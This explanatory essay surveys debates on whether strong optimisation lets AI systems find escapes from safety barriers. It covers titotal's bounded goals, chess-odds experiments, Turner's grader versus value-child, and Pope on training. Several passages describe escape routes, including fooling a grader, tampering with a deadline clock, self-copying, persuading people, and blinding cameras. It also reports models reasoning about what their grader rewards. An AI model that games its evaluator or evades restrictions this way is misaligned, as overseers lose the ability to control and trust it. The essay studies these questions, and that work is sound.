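Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses random numbers to illustrate the effect of selection. If we draw one number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4.) If we draw a million and keep the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4, because on average about 32 of them do. This process picks out the extreme case, where rare errors matter, without any hostile intent.

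Garrabrant's other example shows how a small mistake in the objective can matter more as selection gets stronger. Suppose we draw numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the number we keep is above 0.499 about 51% of the time. If we measure from 0.501 instead, the figure is about 49%, so the difference hardly matters. With ten thousand draws, the number we keep is almost always close to 1 if we measure from 0.499 and close to 0 if we measure from 0.501, so the same small difference now decides the result.

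This jump happens only because the two targets lie on either side of the midpoint. If we move the target from 0.3 to 0.302, the winner stays close to 1 however many numbers we draw. So strong selection makes only some small mistakes decisive, and a designer may not know whether theirs is harmless.

Selection also works only when a suitable option exists. Garrabrant's opening puzzle illustrates this. The number 82,000 uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in any base from 2 to 5. In 2018 nobody had proved that no number above 1 does so in every base from 2 to 6, but a search up to 2,000 digits had found none, and a rough probability calculation suggests that none exists. Garrabrant would rather stake the world on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying the world. A commenter objected that this works against the post's main point, since a superintelligence can't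 find a number that doesn't exist.

Independent draws like Garrabrant's wouldn't find one of the bad kilobyte inputs either, so the attacker has to get information from somewhere.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives a good example of how this can happen. A builder writes a program that guards a dangerous action with a twenty-character password, puts the machine in a fortress behind a door with twelve keys, and proves mathematically that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". But the program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly.

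The timing gives the attacker feedback that the builder thought the lock did not provide. If the password consists of 20 lower-case letters, the attacker can now find it one letter at a time, with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses. Even if the delays are so faint that each guess needs a million repeats, that makes at most 520 million tries, compared with about 2 × 10^28 for blind guessing.

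This is probably the best support for the argument, because the builder was careful and the proof was correct. The proof covered the program's answers, but the leak was in how long rejections took. The builder can fix this by making every rejection take the same time, and Arbital notes that security professionals do try to remove this sort of leak.

### What the argument's supporters recommend

Adding more barriers can do little to reduce risk if a single flaw could defeat them all. MIRI's dialogue gives the example of someone worried about thieves reading a password file. They might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, then encrypt that key and hide another, until there are seven hidden keys. If each hiding place had an independent 10% chance of failing, all seven would fail together only once in ten million times. But a single bug might let an intruder read the whole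 disk. If there is a 5% chance of such a bug, the overall risk is at least 5%, however many keys there are.

A better solution is to store only a one-way hash, a scrambled version of the password that the computer can check a guess against but can't feasibly unscramble. The system then no longer relies on the file staying secret.

For AI, the equivalent is a system that does not search for escapes at all. In the dialogue's example, someone tells Yudkowsky that an AI is unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast overnight. Yudkowsky replies that the designers shouldn't have to guess, because they can have the system measure its own improvement and stop past a certain point until a programmer has checked it.

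Arbital turns this into the Omni Test, which asks whether an AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the designers have built the wrong AI, even if they are sure it will never have such powers. Arbital compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA would fix the software rather than work out when the planets will next line up. The test deliberately excludes every limit on what the AI can find or do, so it is useful for judging a design but can't show whether a particular barrier will hold.

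The same reasoning explains the preference for lists of permitted actions over lists of forbidden ones. If the happiness AI had been permitted only to organise files, tell jokes and carry rubbish, a new drug would have needed somebody's approval, however suddenly the AI thought of it.

This helps, but how much depends on how narrow the entries are. "Tell jokes" is fairly narrow, while "give people medical advice" covers a wide range of possible actions. A permitted list also blocks good ideas that nobody has approved yet, which is a serious drawback if the AI's purpose is to have ideas that people wouldn't.

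These recommendations don't depend on the strong form of the claim. Even a 5% chance that a search will find a disastrous escape is a good reason not to run it when something safer would do the job.

### From "likely" to "certain"

The supporters' wording has become more confident over time, though not steadily. *Nearest unblocked strategy* says the next-best option "may be" very similar to the blocked one. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) says that a sufficiently capable system with any moderately wide channel for affecting the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overpowering capabilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as quoted in a review by Steven Adler, that a superintelligence must never try to kill us "because it would succeed".

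Arbital's entry on the safety mindset also goes from a possibility to a flat claim within two paragraphs. It first says that if an AI is to people as people are to mice, it's "possible" that no security would stop it. It then calls security against a superintelligence "unobtainable", before describing what such security might look like if anyone could get it.

Repetition is one way to get from "likely" to "certain". If each patch has a 50% chance of leaving an escape, the chance that at least one of ten patches does so is 99.9%, so the programmers will almost certainly need another patch at some point. This doesn't show that any given patch will fail, and in the story the programmers catch every bad plan except the last.

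The calculation also assumes that the programmers never get better at patching. Suppose instead that the chance of leaving an escape halves with each patch, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%. There is then a 29% chance that no patch leaves an escape, even if the number of patches is unlimited. Much depends on whether the AI's options grow faster than the programmers' understanding of them, as the happiness story assumes.

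A strong optimiser can also get round partial barriers by having many possible attacks. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction that Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed, argues that people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack from a superintelligence and still have covered only a small fraction of them, and that only one needs to work. If a hundred attempts each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. But as with the seven keys, the attempts may not be independent. If they all depend on something that the AI has only a 50% chance of getting, such as a network connection, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be higher than 50%.

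*The Problem* also shows how the supporters' emphasis has changed. The programmers in the happiness story can write a penalty into the AI's objective, but MIRI now thinks that developers are "extremely far" from being able to give a superintelligence even a badly chosen wish, because training tends to produce goals that nobody intended. This makes the story less realistic as a forecast, but Yudkowsky's 2026 essay still lists uncontainability and the widening of options among the fundamental difficulties.

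Reviewers of the 2025 book disagreed about how much the argument establishes. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, the reviewer had always found it plausible that the smartest party could do things no human had dreamed possible, and compared this to the advantage parents have over their children. Lawfare's review listed whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions the book leaves open.

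Neither repetition nor the number of attacks shows that an escape exists. It is often reasonable to expect one in a domain as large as the whole world, but there could easily be none for a particular barrier around a particular system.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is mainly about having only one chance to get things right, but one of its examples is a barrier with a gap. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts along most of its borders. It left the forested Ardennes less protected because its generals calculated that an invading army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, giving them time to respond. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a defence can look sound for years and then fail its first real test, when it is too late to improve it.

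The French had considered the Ardennes route, though, and some of their own war games had suggested that Germany might use it. They misjudged how long it would take. So the example is better evidence that people misjudge how hard an escape is than that they fail to imagine one. One commenter on the essay thought that the real disagreement was about how much people can learn from weaker AI systems before they meet a dangerous one, and that the essay doesn't settle this.

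## The objection that every real optimiser has limits

Supporters of the argument from optimisation pressure rarely deny that real optimisers have limits. They tend to answer that a more powerful optimiser would succeed. Whether that answer helps them depends on what they are claiming.

### Keys and master keys

Every front door in a street has a key that opens it. It doesn't follow that a master key opens every door. If there is a master key, it doesn't follow that the stranger standing outside number 12 has it. Three similar claims are possible about barriers:

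- For every barrier, there is some possible optimiser that beats it.
- There is some possible optimiser that beats every barrier.
- This particular system beats this particular barrier.

Anyone deciding whether to switch on a system needs to know about that particular system and that particular barrier, and neither general claim settles the matter. Even the claim that every barrier can be overcome by something is sometimes false, since no player can force a win at noughts and crosses.

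Passwords show why the order matters. A machine that can make 10^18 guesses, which takes about 32 years at a billion a second, can try every password of twelve lower-case letters but not every password of thirteen. A machine with 26 times the budget could manage thirteen letters but not fourteen. However long the password is, some machine could crack it, but no single machine could crack passwords of every length, because the owner can always add a letter.

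The fact that every barrier can be beaten by some optimiser implies that one optimiser can beat them all if two conditions hold. There must be a hardest barrier, and optimisers must form a single ranking in which each can do everything that weaker ones can. Whatever beats the hardest barrier then beats the rest. People who speak of a "sufficiently powerful" optimiser tend to assume both conditions. Passwords violate the first, and the second often fails because skills differ in kind. For example, a locksmith who can open every door may be unable to get past a guard dog that a clumsy burglar could distract with food.

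### The unbeatability hypothesis

The pseudonymous blogger titotal has applied the objection to AI, starting from a conversation much like the story of the happiness AI. Somebody proposes that a powerful AI should make as many paperclips as possible without displeasing people, and a critic finds a loophole. The proposer keeps adding constraints and the critic keeps finding loopholes until the proposer gives up, and people conclude that no set of constraints would work.

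titotal thinks the conversation is a good argument that some AI systems could be dangerous, but that the conclusion needs a premise which nobody has stated. titotal calls it the unbeatability hypothesis: the chance of a successful AI takeover never falls below some high level, however many constraints the designers add. If the hypothesis is false, the chance might be 99% with the original goal, 90% after one constraint and 80% after another. The critic's loopholes are then bug reports, and the sensible response is to keep going.

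The case against the hypothesis uses two levels of capability. X is the level an AI would need to take over the world with no constraints, and Y is the higher level it would need with them. The argument has three premises:

1. Every AI will find some tasks too difficult.
2. Designers can add constraints until Y is far above X. Someone who could train to run a marathon would find it vastly harder to run one in under two hours with broken legs.
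3. More capable AIs are harder to build than less capable ones, so early powerful AIs are much more likely to be below Y than above it.

titotal concludes that designers can make the chance of a takeover by an early AI very small.

This is a fair reply to the conversation about paperclips. A critic who can always describe another escape has shown that people can imagine one for each set of constraints, but not that the escapes stay equally easy. titotal challenges critics to go several rounds further and then ask whether their last loophole is much harder to carry out than their first. But the argument gives no way to measure Y, so a designer could wrongly believe that a system is far below it. The conclusion also applies only to early systems.

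### Bounded goals and time limits

One of titotal's proposals is to give an AI a bounded goal, which offers no further reward after a certain point. For example, an AI running a paperclip factory might have the goal of making exactly one paperclip. It would have no reason to conquer the world, even if it could, because it could make the paperclip with the factory's own machine.

A bound on the score can reverse an AI's choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI can either make a million paperclips in its factory for certain or attempt a takeover that has a one-in-a-billion chance of yielding 10^50 paperclips. The takeover yields 10^41 paperclips on average, so an AI that maximises the expected number will attempt it. If the score stops rising at a million paperclips, the takeover's expected score is only 0.001, and the AI will run the factory. The takeover is as difficult as before, so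 the bound affects the third step of the argument, choice, rather than reach.

A bound may not be enough if the AI maximises its chance of reaching it. If the factory succeeds 99.9% of the time and some drastic plan would succeed 99.99% of the time, the drastic plan still scores higher. titotal suggests replacing "maximise the probability" with a threshold, such as a probability above 99%. Both plans now pass, so the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer either. titotal expects it to choose whichever is easier. That is plausible, but it assumes that the AI also dislikes effort, which designers would have to build in. (A quantiliser avoids this particular problem by choosing at random from a trusted distribution.)

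Another proposal is to limit the AI's time, for example by asking it to make as many paperclips as possible in one minute. An AI might be able to design a microscopic factory that turns everything it touches into paperclips, but it probably couldn't build one in a minute. A time limit also removes the incentive to wait, since an AI that cares only about the next month gains nothing by behaving well for twenty years while it becomes more powerful.

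titotal admits that each limit has holes when used alone. An AI with a deadline could release a machine that went on destroying things after the deadline had passed. The suggested remedy is to combine limits: make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any human death or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. The deadline rules out a long period of hiding, and the condition about deaths counts against the runaway machine.

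Some readers objected that an AI with enough limits to be safe might not be very useful. One that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning. titotal suggests splitting large jobs into short ones, but that works only if someone already knows how to split them. Developers who accept tight limits may also lose customers to those who don't.

titotal replied that developers have their own reasons to avoid disasters, including lawsuits and regulation, and that even loose limits help. A cap of a trillion paperclips would hardly bother a manufacturer, but by titotal's estimate it would cut the expected gain from a takeover by something like fifty orders of magnitude. titotal says a limit of a hundred years would do the same. It would cap the gain, but a hundred years is ample time to hide and gather strength, so it would lose much of what made the one-minute limit attractive.

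### Barriers that fail together

Another reader objected that constraints can share weaknesses because the same people think of them all. The defenders of medieval France could have kept adding pikemen, archers, cavalry, walls and trenches. But an attack that got past the pikemen because nobody in the Middle Ages had imagined it, such as one by aircraft, would probably have got past the rest too. Similarly, if an enemy has a 50% chance of breaching a wall of red bricks, building a wall of blue bricks behind it doesn't reduce the chance of getting through both to 25%, because whatever breaks red bricks will probably break blue ones.

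Suppose each barrier stops 90% of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, three of them let through 10% of 10% of 10%, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attempts get past every barrier for a shared reason, such as a fault in the computer that runs them all. Each barrier can still stop 90% of attempts if faults in that barrier alone let through another 5%.

| Number of barriers | Attempts that get through if failures are independent | Attempts that get through if 5% beat every barrier |
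|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.00% |

Testing the barriers one at a time would not show whether they share a weakness, because each stops 90% of attempts in both cases. If they were tested together, about one attempt in a thousand would get past three independent barriers, and about fifty in a thousand would get past three with the shared weakness. MIRI's seven hidden keys had the same problem. Once there are two or three barriers, working on the shared weakness helps more than adding barriers of the same kind. Repairing half of the weakness would cut the share of attempts that get past every barrier to about 2.5%, while adding a thousand more barriers would leave it at 5%.

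A shared weakness partly supports the unbeatability hypothesis, because it sets a minimum chance of failure. But the hypothesis requires a high minimum, and 5% is too low. To defend the hypothesis, a critic has to argue that the shared weakness is large.

titotal's combined goal has an obvious candidate. The limits on paperclips, money, time and deaths are all parts of one objective, so if training fails to give the AI that objective, they could all fail at once. titotal concedes that an AI might tamper with the clock that enforces its deadline, and says the argument is mainly about choosing a safe goal, which leaves the problem of getting an AI to adopt it. MIRI, given its doubts on that point, would presumably put the shared weakness far above 5%.

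titotal's answer to the example of France was that nobody could conquer it in one second, including the time for preparation. This is a better answer than it may sound. Another wall blocks one more route, whereas a shortage of time affects every route, including those that the defenders haven't imagined. It does depend on the deadline being real. An invading army can't ignore a shortage of time, but an AI whose deadline is only a line in its objective might.

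### A handicap that stopped working

A different reply to titotal is that capability may rise past Y. Some readers expected this to happen quickly, or thought speed alone would put an early AI far beyond people. titotal answered that thinking faster doesn't help a system whose beliefs are badly wrong, and that even a superintelligence would have limits. Neither side could say where Y was.

Chess provides a small test, because a handicap raises the skill a player needs to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal played against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. titotal's estimated Elo rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's was 3549. A gap that large gives the weaker player about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

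When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by playing safely and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about fifty games to win once. The missing queen mattered, contrary to an argument by the video maker Robert Miles. He had compared people fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent.

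Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, pointed out that Stockfish wasn't built to play with a material handicap. It assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that a perfect player would see through. A human master giving odds to a beginner would set such traps constantly. Another engine, LeelaQueenOdds, was trained against a model of strong human players and did much better without its queen. One reader concluded that this severely undermined the experiment's main result.

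Later results from the same family of engines support that reader's view. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that when the engine plays blitz without its queen, a person now needs to be close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes. At the Jerusalem event, club players and masters had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move, and the engine usually started without a rook. In the 31 games with that handicap, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Nobody beat it with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

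Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the engine's handicap games, then offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score in thirty consecutive blitz games. The engine gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with an overall score of 20 to 14.

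A queen handicap that was enough for an amateur against Stockfish would not be enough for the same amateur against Leela in blitz. This is at least partly because Leela, the newer engine, trained for a different task, and skill at ordinary chess doesn't determine skill at overcoming a handicap. A designer might therefore find that a barrier holds against the most capable system available, then see it fail against one that is no stronger in general but has trained on that kind of problem. Newer AI models have also passed tests that stopped older ones, though their general ability had risen too.

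More time for the defenders raised Y again. Playing without a rook, the engine had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters in the world's top fifty, who usually had three minutes each plus two seconds a move, but 2321 in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a classical match would be fair against an opponent rated around 2400 (an international master) at rook odds, and around 2600 (a strong grandmaster) at knight odds. More training would not help an engine that had only its king.

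It is uncertain how far any of this applies outside chess. Several readers noted that a clever AI with few resources could avoid an open fight, make allies and gather strength in secret, none of which a chess engine can do. titotal agrees that secrets and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, and that we can't learn from the experiment what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI. The experiment can still refute the claim that the cleverer side always wins, because one counterexample is enough, even an unrealistic one.

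### A cow of infinite weight

Much of the mathematical work on powerful agents is about perfect optimisers, which have no limits. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that in many simple decision problems, the best policy for most reward functions (the rules that score an agent's results) keeps the agent's options open. The paper treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", and predicts that later work will extend the results to the policies that real systems learn.

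Two alignment researchers argued about whether such results are useful for understanding limited systems. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo argues that thinking about optimal policies is misguided because they are nothing like real behaviour. For example, the best possible arrangement of a human's neurons for reproduction would probably include vast knowledge at birth, which doesn't help predict what people do.

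Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, disagreed. Turner said that researchers often train agents with methods that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, at least when a table can hold a value for every situation. In Turner's view, anyone who thinks a design is safe in practice but unsafe at the optimum should have a good explanation. Turner added that perfect agents are easier to analyse, so it is better to start with them and then add the differences that matter than to refuse to consider them.

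Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight. The model might appear to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it really predicted that the cow would swallow the space around it and the bottom of the hill would fall in. On this view, unlimited search differs from intelligence and only looks similar at the limit. The optimal policy in a small problem is a cheat sheet, and reading answers off it isn't a skill. Ngo also noted that someone can know almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft and still be sure that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, won't take over the world.

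Turner answered that perfect agents can help to rule things out. Turner couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but was confident that Kasparov wouldn't allow a checkmate in two moves. In the same way, if people can see that most goals go better when an agent isn't switched off, a smarter agent can see it too. Turner contrasted this with a bad argument. If some convoluted series of actions would give an agent godlike powers, almost every perfect agent would perform it, but we can learn nothing from this about a real agent, which would have no idea that the series existed.

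A claim about barriers that holds for a perfect optimiser also holds for a limited one when the winning move is easy to find, but may not when the move is hidden. The argument from optimisation pressure often concerns hidden moves, such as an escape that no human has thought of, which is more like the route to godhood than like avoiding checkmate in two.

Turner seems to have since come to agree with Ngo. A later note at the top of one of Turner's replies, unsigned but evidently by Turner, says that Ngo was "very right" and that failing to listen had made "my work way less impactful". Turner still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about the goals an agent uses in its own planning rather than about the best policy for the reward it trained on.

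The remaining, more modest defence is that the ideal case shows the direction in which real optimisers are moving. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner accepts that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but points out that researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, are trying to bring them closer to the optimum. Yudkowsky argues in *Perfect rolling sphere* (2015) that people probably can't analyse the realistic case until they understand the ideal one.

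Physicists do make progress by starting with an idealised model and correcting it. *Beyond the spherical cow* (2026), a news article from the American Institute of Physics, describes work by Benjamin Lehmann that takes the sphere as the first term in a series and uses later terms to correct the shape. This works because the cow's true shape differs from a sphere by a finite amount. It is much less clear how to correct a model that assumes unlimited computing power.

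Knowing the direction of an effect is also less useful than knowing its size. After falling for a minute, a skydiver would be travelling at nearly 590 metres a second without air, but at only about 55 with it. The ideal model correctly predicts that the skydiver falls, but a parachute designer needs the speed with air. The direction can be wrong too. In Huang and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, accuracy fell when n was large, but a researcher who knew only that would have missed the early gains.

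*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. It states the idea more generally than the earlier theorems, which assume that an agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. But it finds limits to how well the idea predicts the behaviour of real agents, and argues that the prediction is more likely to hold where agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Anyone who uses such results to argue against relying on a barrier therefore has to consider what the system behind it could gain by getting out.

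### What an informative model would need

A simple model can leave out the thing in dispute. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a rocket that Alice has pointed at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can get many facts wrong and still help settle this disagreement, but a model in which the Moon stays still can't.

They apply the same test to their reconstruction of the argument about extreme optimisation and extinction. For each premise, they ask what a model must contain to capture the reason behind it. They add a general requirement that somebody designed or chose the model to be reasonably accurate.

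| What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Things people care about, such as happiness, are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can change or take apart almost anything | An online conference venue full of objects that do nothing |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
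| The agent has at least one of four routes round a restriction | A model of the Earth built inside the computer game Minecraft |
| Somebody has tried to make the model accurate | Chess, when used as a model of a medieval war |

The four routes correspond to ways a restriction might fail. The model could contain other agents who respond to what the AI does, so the AI might persuade one to act for it. The model could let the AI copy itself. It could make the restriction a physical part of the world, which the AI might damage. Or it could contain possibilities that the AI's designers don't know about. In one example from Kovarik and colleagues, people tell a robot to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might talk someone into doing things for it, build a second robot, break its own cameras so that it can't see the chalk, or find a trick nobody expected.

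A theorist also wants a model that experts can solve, which means finding nearly optimal strategies and proving that they are nearly optimal. This requirement conflicts with the others. A small problem is solvable largely because somebody has already listed its objects, actions and outcomes. Noughts and crosses, for instance, is easy to solve because it leaves out everything a player might do away from the board. The real world meets every requirement except solvability. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a rigorous theoretical test may be extremely difficult, while testing the claim experimentally might require building the powerful AI that people are worried about.

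This counts against confident claims on both sides. A proof that a perfect agent escapes from a small artificial world, or that it stays in, doesn't show that a real system would do the same with a real barrier. The chess games also fail most of the conditions, so we can't use them to estimate how large an advantage people would need over an AI. The conditions are only a minimum, so a model that meets them all could still be misleading.

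Kovarik and colleagues think the question can still be studied by splitting it into parts that simpler models can handle. For example, a model with no humans in it could show whether an agent that can copy itself gets around a restriction that applies only to the original, even though it couldn't show whether an escape would end in extinction.

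## The objection that some systems do not search for escapes

A system may fail to escape because it lacks the ability or because it never tries. The objection from limits concerns the first case. Some critics think AI systems could be closer to the second, in which case their ability to escape would matter much less.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano made an early version of this objection in the comments under Arbital's story of the happiness AI. He agreed that the programmers' patches would keep failing, but he took this as a reason to drop the design, which would probably fail for many other reasons too. People can't write down exactly what they value, so he thought they have to build systems that don't maximise anything written down. He also suspected that many AI researchers who dismiss the problem just mean that they don't expect advanced systems to have explicit goals.

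One alternative is an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest. Yudkowsky answered that advanced agents will end up maximising something over a rich domain, and bet that approval-directed agents would too once somebody worked out the design in detail.

This is a prediction about designs that nobody had yet specified, so it can't show that every advanced system maximises something. But it seems likely to hold for this design, because "whichever action its overseer would rate most highly" already describes a maximum. How much that matters depends on the number of available actions. An agent choosing between four buttons has little chance of finding one that fools its overseer. If it instead writes a 200-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it has 10^800 possible messages, and some of the readable ones may be very manipulative.

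Alex Turner draws a similar line. He thinks an approval-directed agent with a few simple actions would be fairly tame in this respect, while a clever one that could write a few paragraphs would find ways to exploit its overseer. But he doesn't think all capable agents have this problem.

### The two children

Some proposals for safe AI combine an actor that suggests plans with a grader that scores them. A grader is any procedure that scores plans or outputs and whose score another process tries to raise. Designers who want diamonds might train the actor to find the plan that the grader predicts will produce the most diamonds. Turner objects that this actor aims for high scores rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader serves its aim as well as one that produces many diamonds.

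Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. Suppose she can make him care either about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

At first nobody could tell the children apart. But evaluation-child picks his plans by imagining the score his mother would give them, and he eventually learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher. Plans that keep him near the gym get slightly better marks than they deserve, so he does a bit less homework and spends more time there. When he is much cleverer, he studies how her judgement works and finds an absurd plan, to scrawl symbols on a blackboard with his head at a particular angle. For some reason his model of her scores this at ten million, when a good plan usually gets 8 or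 9, so he considers it far better than any good plan.

Value-child's mother has the same blind spots, but he isn't trying to get a high rating. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he expects that listening will leave him daydreaming through maths, so he makes an excuse and walks off. He can misjudge which plans involve hard work, but if he follows a plan that doesn't, he fails to do what he wanted. So he has a reason to avoid errors in his own judgement, whereas evaluation-child has a reason to look for errors in his mother's.

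A person can use a score without being like evaluation-child. Turner gives the example of thinking up five things to do with his brother and choosing the one that sounds most fun. He would be like evaluation-child only if his one goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

Turner accepts nearly all of the argument from optimisation pressure as applied to evaluation-child. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat cleverer. He doesn't think a simpler goal would help much, since an actor trying to maximise a grader's opinion of how well it pets dogs would also fool the grader. He disputes the third step, choice, and the assumption that a capable agent must search every plan it can for the one with the highest score.

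The number of plans each child considers also matters. Suppose one plan in a million would fool value-child into thinking that he was working hard. If he considers three plans a day, he will come across such a plan about once every 900 years. If the same share of plans would fool evaluation-child's mother, and he can search a billion plans, he will find about a thousand that would fool her and choose the one that fools her most.

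### Whose error is it?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's picture seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds directly. The AI values diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from how the programmer understands them. If the AI finds something that counts as a diamond only on its own understanding, the programmer will consider it an exploit, while the AI will consider it a brilliant new way to make diamonds.

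Other readers gave examples of agents that do not fool themselves or anyone else. One is an "almost-value-child" who values doing difficult things, so he signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Another is an AI that values diamonds and also, by an accident of training, a lookalike that its designers consider worthless. It fills the universe with the lookalikes and is satisfied.

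Byrnes is right about this. Whether something is an escape depends on what the designers wanted, so a system can take one without looking for it, just by doing what it values. The calculation about value-child assumed that only one plan in a million would fool him. If his values are the problem, a third of his plans might be bad from his mother's point of view, and he would come across one on his first day.

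Byrnes also thought that Turner was objecting to simple graders that never change, and that a better grader might update as it learned or give lower scores to plans that seemed shady. After they talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing and added a note that he was criticising only systems in which the grader's score is the main or only thing that the actor pursues. This narrows his claim, because many systems will use some kind of score when they plan.

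Turner conceded several other points. One reader suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make this kind of mistake. He also agreed that an agent with several values might mislead itself, as when someone who wants a gold-plated laptop decides that buying it would be good for the economy. And he wrote that a value-child with bad values would kill people. He maintained only that such an agent isn't searching for its own errors.

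The researcher Wei Dai thought even this might not be much comfort. People don't usually try to deceive themselves, but quite a few join cults or invent crazy ideologies, so a limited amount of searching seems to be enough to come across dangerous ideas. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much searching as a society does. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but pointed out that people who fall for them have often met someone trying to win them over.

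Turner's distinction therefore protects against rare errors that only a determined search would find, but it does little about common ones. Designers still have to get the right values into the system. One reader raised this problem by asking, only partly rhetorically, how the mother makes her son value hard work.

Training on rewards doesn't automatically produce either child. Turner stresses that rewards during training shape what an agent does, but it need not end up wanting them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, mentions a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right. The agent had learned neither to value coins nor to look for mistakes in its reward.

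The same paper calls a model a reward-seeker if it aims to be scored well by whatever process judges it, rather than to behave as its designers intended. It cites findings that several leading models, at some point in training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward without being prompted to. So evaluation-child is more than a thought experiment. But a model that reasons this way doesn't necessarily care only about its score, just as a student who asks what the examiners are looking for may still be interested in the subject.

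### Is training an adversary?

Arbital's entry on the safety mindset says that AI safety has much in common with computer security, because designers in both fields may face something clever that finds routes they did not foresee. Quintin Pope thinks this comparison misleads people about training, because the laws that determine what a training process produces are not an adversary looking for a way round the designer's precautions.

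Pope compares a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks with a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Attackers will study the security product, and before long it will block almost none of their attacks. Using the training technique once won't make it less effective the next time, because gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers during training, doesn't adapt to defeat it.

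Pope also doubts that a system wants whatever its training optimised. Water settles where its gravitational energy is lowest, but it doesn't dig out lake beds to sink further. The human brain gets a lot of practice at predicting what a person will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the task easier. Pope later admitted that he had overstated the point about people, since some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable things are, but he still thinks people rarely care much about predicting what they will see.

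One reader agreed with Pope that training is neutral but thought it could turn the designers' choice of data and objective into an adversary, an AI that reasons about their precautions and how to get round them. Pope had already accepted that a bad enough failure would create an adversary and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. They disagreed about how likely such a failure is. The reader thought most combinations of data and objective would fail to produce an AI with good values, so designers need a security mindset when choosing them. Pope thought the field had made enormous progress, mainly because large models learn so much from ordinary text that they can often generalise as intended from a limited set of examples.

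Pope's point also weakens the argument from optimisation pressure less than it may seem to, because the argument doesn't need an enemy, as Garrabrant showed with random numbers. Training reinforces any behaviour that arises and scores well, even if it scores well for the wrong reason. Training does not become more adversarial when the designers correct the score, but it may still settle on another behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason.

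Without an enemy, designers can also measure how often a training method fails in tests and expect roughly the same failure rate when they use it again on a similar model. They couldn't count on that with a burglar, or with a model that had worked out when they were testing it.

### Imitating people

Systems trained by imitation learning may not search for escapes. Such a system learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person. Better training makes the imitator harder to tell from a human, so in this case more optimisation pressure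 leads towards a fairly safe system.

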